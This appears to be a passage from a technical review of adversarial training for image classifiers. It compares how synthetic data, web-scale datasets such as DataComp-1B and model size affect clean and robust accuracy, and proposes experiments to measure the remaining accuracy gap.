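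The gains may be small because 4 million images are only about three times ImageNet's training set, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network had 6,000 distinct generated images for every original. But that can't be the only reason, since as few as 100,000 generated images, twice the training set, raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.7 points. The pretrained starting point may already supply much of what generated images would add. Wu, Huang and colleagues (*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, 2025) also note that earlier attempts to use synthetic data on ImageNet brought limited improvements. They found that the training loss oscillated, which led to overfitting, and proposed ways to reduce it.

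### Adversarial training on web images

Two projects instead trained on real images at a much larger scale, using DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.4 billion captioned images from the web.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called AdvXL. To save compute, nearly all of the training used small images, 84 pixels wide, and only two or three attack steps, followed by brief training at higher resolutions. The largest network, ViT-g/14, beat the previous record for ℓ∞ robust accuracy on ImageNet by 11.4 points.

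Wang, Li and colleagues released two networks trained on the same images with the same schedule. ViT-H/14 has 83.9% clean and 69.8% robust accuracy. The larger ViT-g/14 has the same clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy, a gain of 1.2 points. Clean accuracy may have stopped improving with network size, but two networks are too few to show a trend.

The adversarially trained ViT-g/14 has a clean accuracy of 83.9%, which is higher than the largest standard XCiT and about 9 points higher than the ViT-B/16 trained with generated images. Both comparisons mix the effects of data and network size. Measuring the gap fairly requires a standard ViT-g/14 trained on the same web images, which would probably be much more accurate than the XCiT.

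*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied adversarial training to CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP can classify images without training on a dataset's labels, by comparing each image with short descriptions of the classes. The researchers trained their model, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from the start, using about 5.8 billion images, counting repeats. They compared it with OpenAI's standard CLIP and with TeCoA and FARE, two models that started as OpenAI's CLIP and were then briefly adversarially trained on ImageNet.

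| Model | Clean, ImageNet | Robust, ImageNet at 4/255 | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Clean, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, standard | 76.6% | 0% | 94.9% | 77.5% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 78.4% | 19.8% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 76.3% | 23.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 95.1% | 46.1% |

On clean CIFAR-10 images, the two models whose adversarial training used only ImageNet were 16 to 19 points less accurate than the standard model, while ΔCLIP was slightly more accurate. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the short training overfitted to ImageNet, which fits the view that adversarial training loses clean accuracy when its data are too limited. But on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers, ΔCLIP is 31 points behind OpenAI's model, though Wang, Xie and colleagues note that training on OpenAI's private data tends to give an advantage on that test.

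The gap depends on which standard model is used for comparison. ΔCLIP trails OpenAI's model by 1.8 points on ImageNet but leads OpenCLIP, another standard model, by 2.0 points (74.8% to 72.8%). It is also a larger network than either, and it trained on more varied images, with additional synthetic captions. The near-zero gap therefore shows that web-scale adversarial training can produce a useful model, but not that the gap has closed between models of the same size trained on the same data.

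### Large datasets without adversarial training

Data alone does not make a network robust to ℓ∞ attacks. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million images, classified none of the attacked ImageNet images correctly. Salvatore and colleagues found that the images CLIP confidently matches to "a photo of a cat" vary in about 2,650 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real cat photographs. By this measure, CLIP is not much closer to human vision than a standard network trained on CIFAR-10.

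In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied how training data affects the robustness of 36 existing models, each trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks included colour changes, geometric patterns laid over the image, added objects, noise and artistic styles. These attacks do not limit the size of the change or use the network's gradients. The study measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that an attack causes a model to misclassify.

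When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted the number of training images and the number of parameters together, ten times as many images went with an attack success rate only 0.46 points lower, and ten times as many parameters with one 12.5 points lower. When they fitted each factor alone, the differences were 3.2 points for images and 13.4 points for parameters. Larger models usually train on more images, and the two had a correlation of 0.59 in this group, so the separate estimate for images included some of the effect of model size.

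Data mattered more in their comparison of CLIP models with the same architecture, where models trained on more images were almost always more robust. Image quality also mattered. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, slightly below the rates of models trained on about 155 times as many.

These results differ from the CIFAR-10 law, where data and network size matter about equally, but the two studies measure different things. Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 models with different training methods and data sources, and none had large-scale adversarial training. They counted only images that each model first classified correctly, so their results leave out clean accuracy and can't show whether more data narrows the accuracy gap.

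### Experiments that would settle the point

The most direct test on CIFAR-10 would extend Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments to standard training. For each combination of architecture and dataset, researchers would train a standard network on the same images and record the clean error of both the standard and the adversarially trained network. They would fit a formula with the same three terms to each set of errors. The difference between the two constant terms would estimate the gap that remains with unlimited data and network size.

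The datasets would need to cover a wider range than 5 to 100 million images, because the data term shrinks so slowly that a small permanent gap would look like a slowly closing one within that range. Some runs should also train on a smaller dataset for as long as others train on a larger one, to separate the effect of new images from that of longer training. To test the effect of invalid images, researchers could train two otherwise identical networks, one with the usual attacks and one without any attack that changes what people see in the image. If the second network recovers clean accuracy that more data does not, part of the gap comes from the perturbation budget.

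On ImageNet, researchers could train ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 on a tenth, a third and all of DataComp-1B, with and without attacks, for the same number of steps each time. This would show whether more images, a larger network or both shrink the gap.
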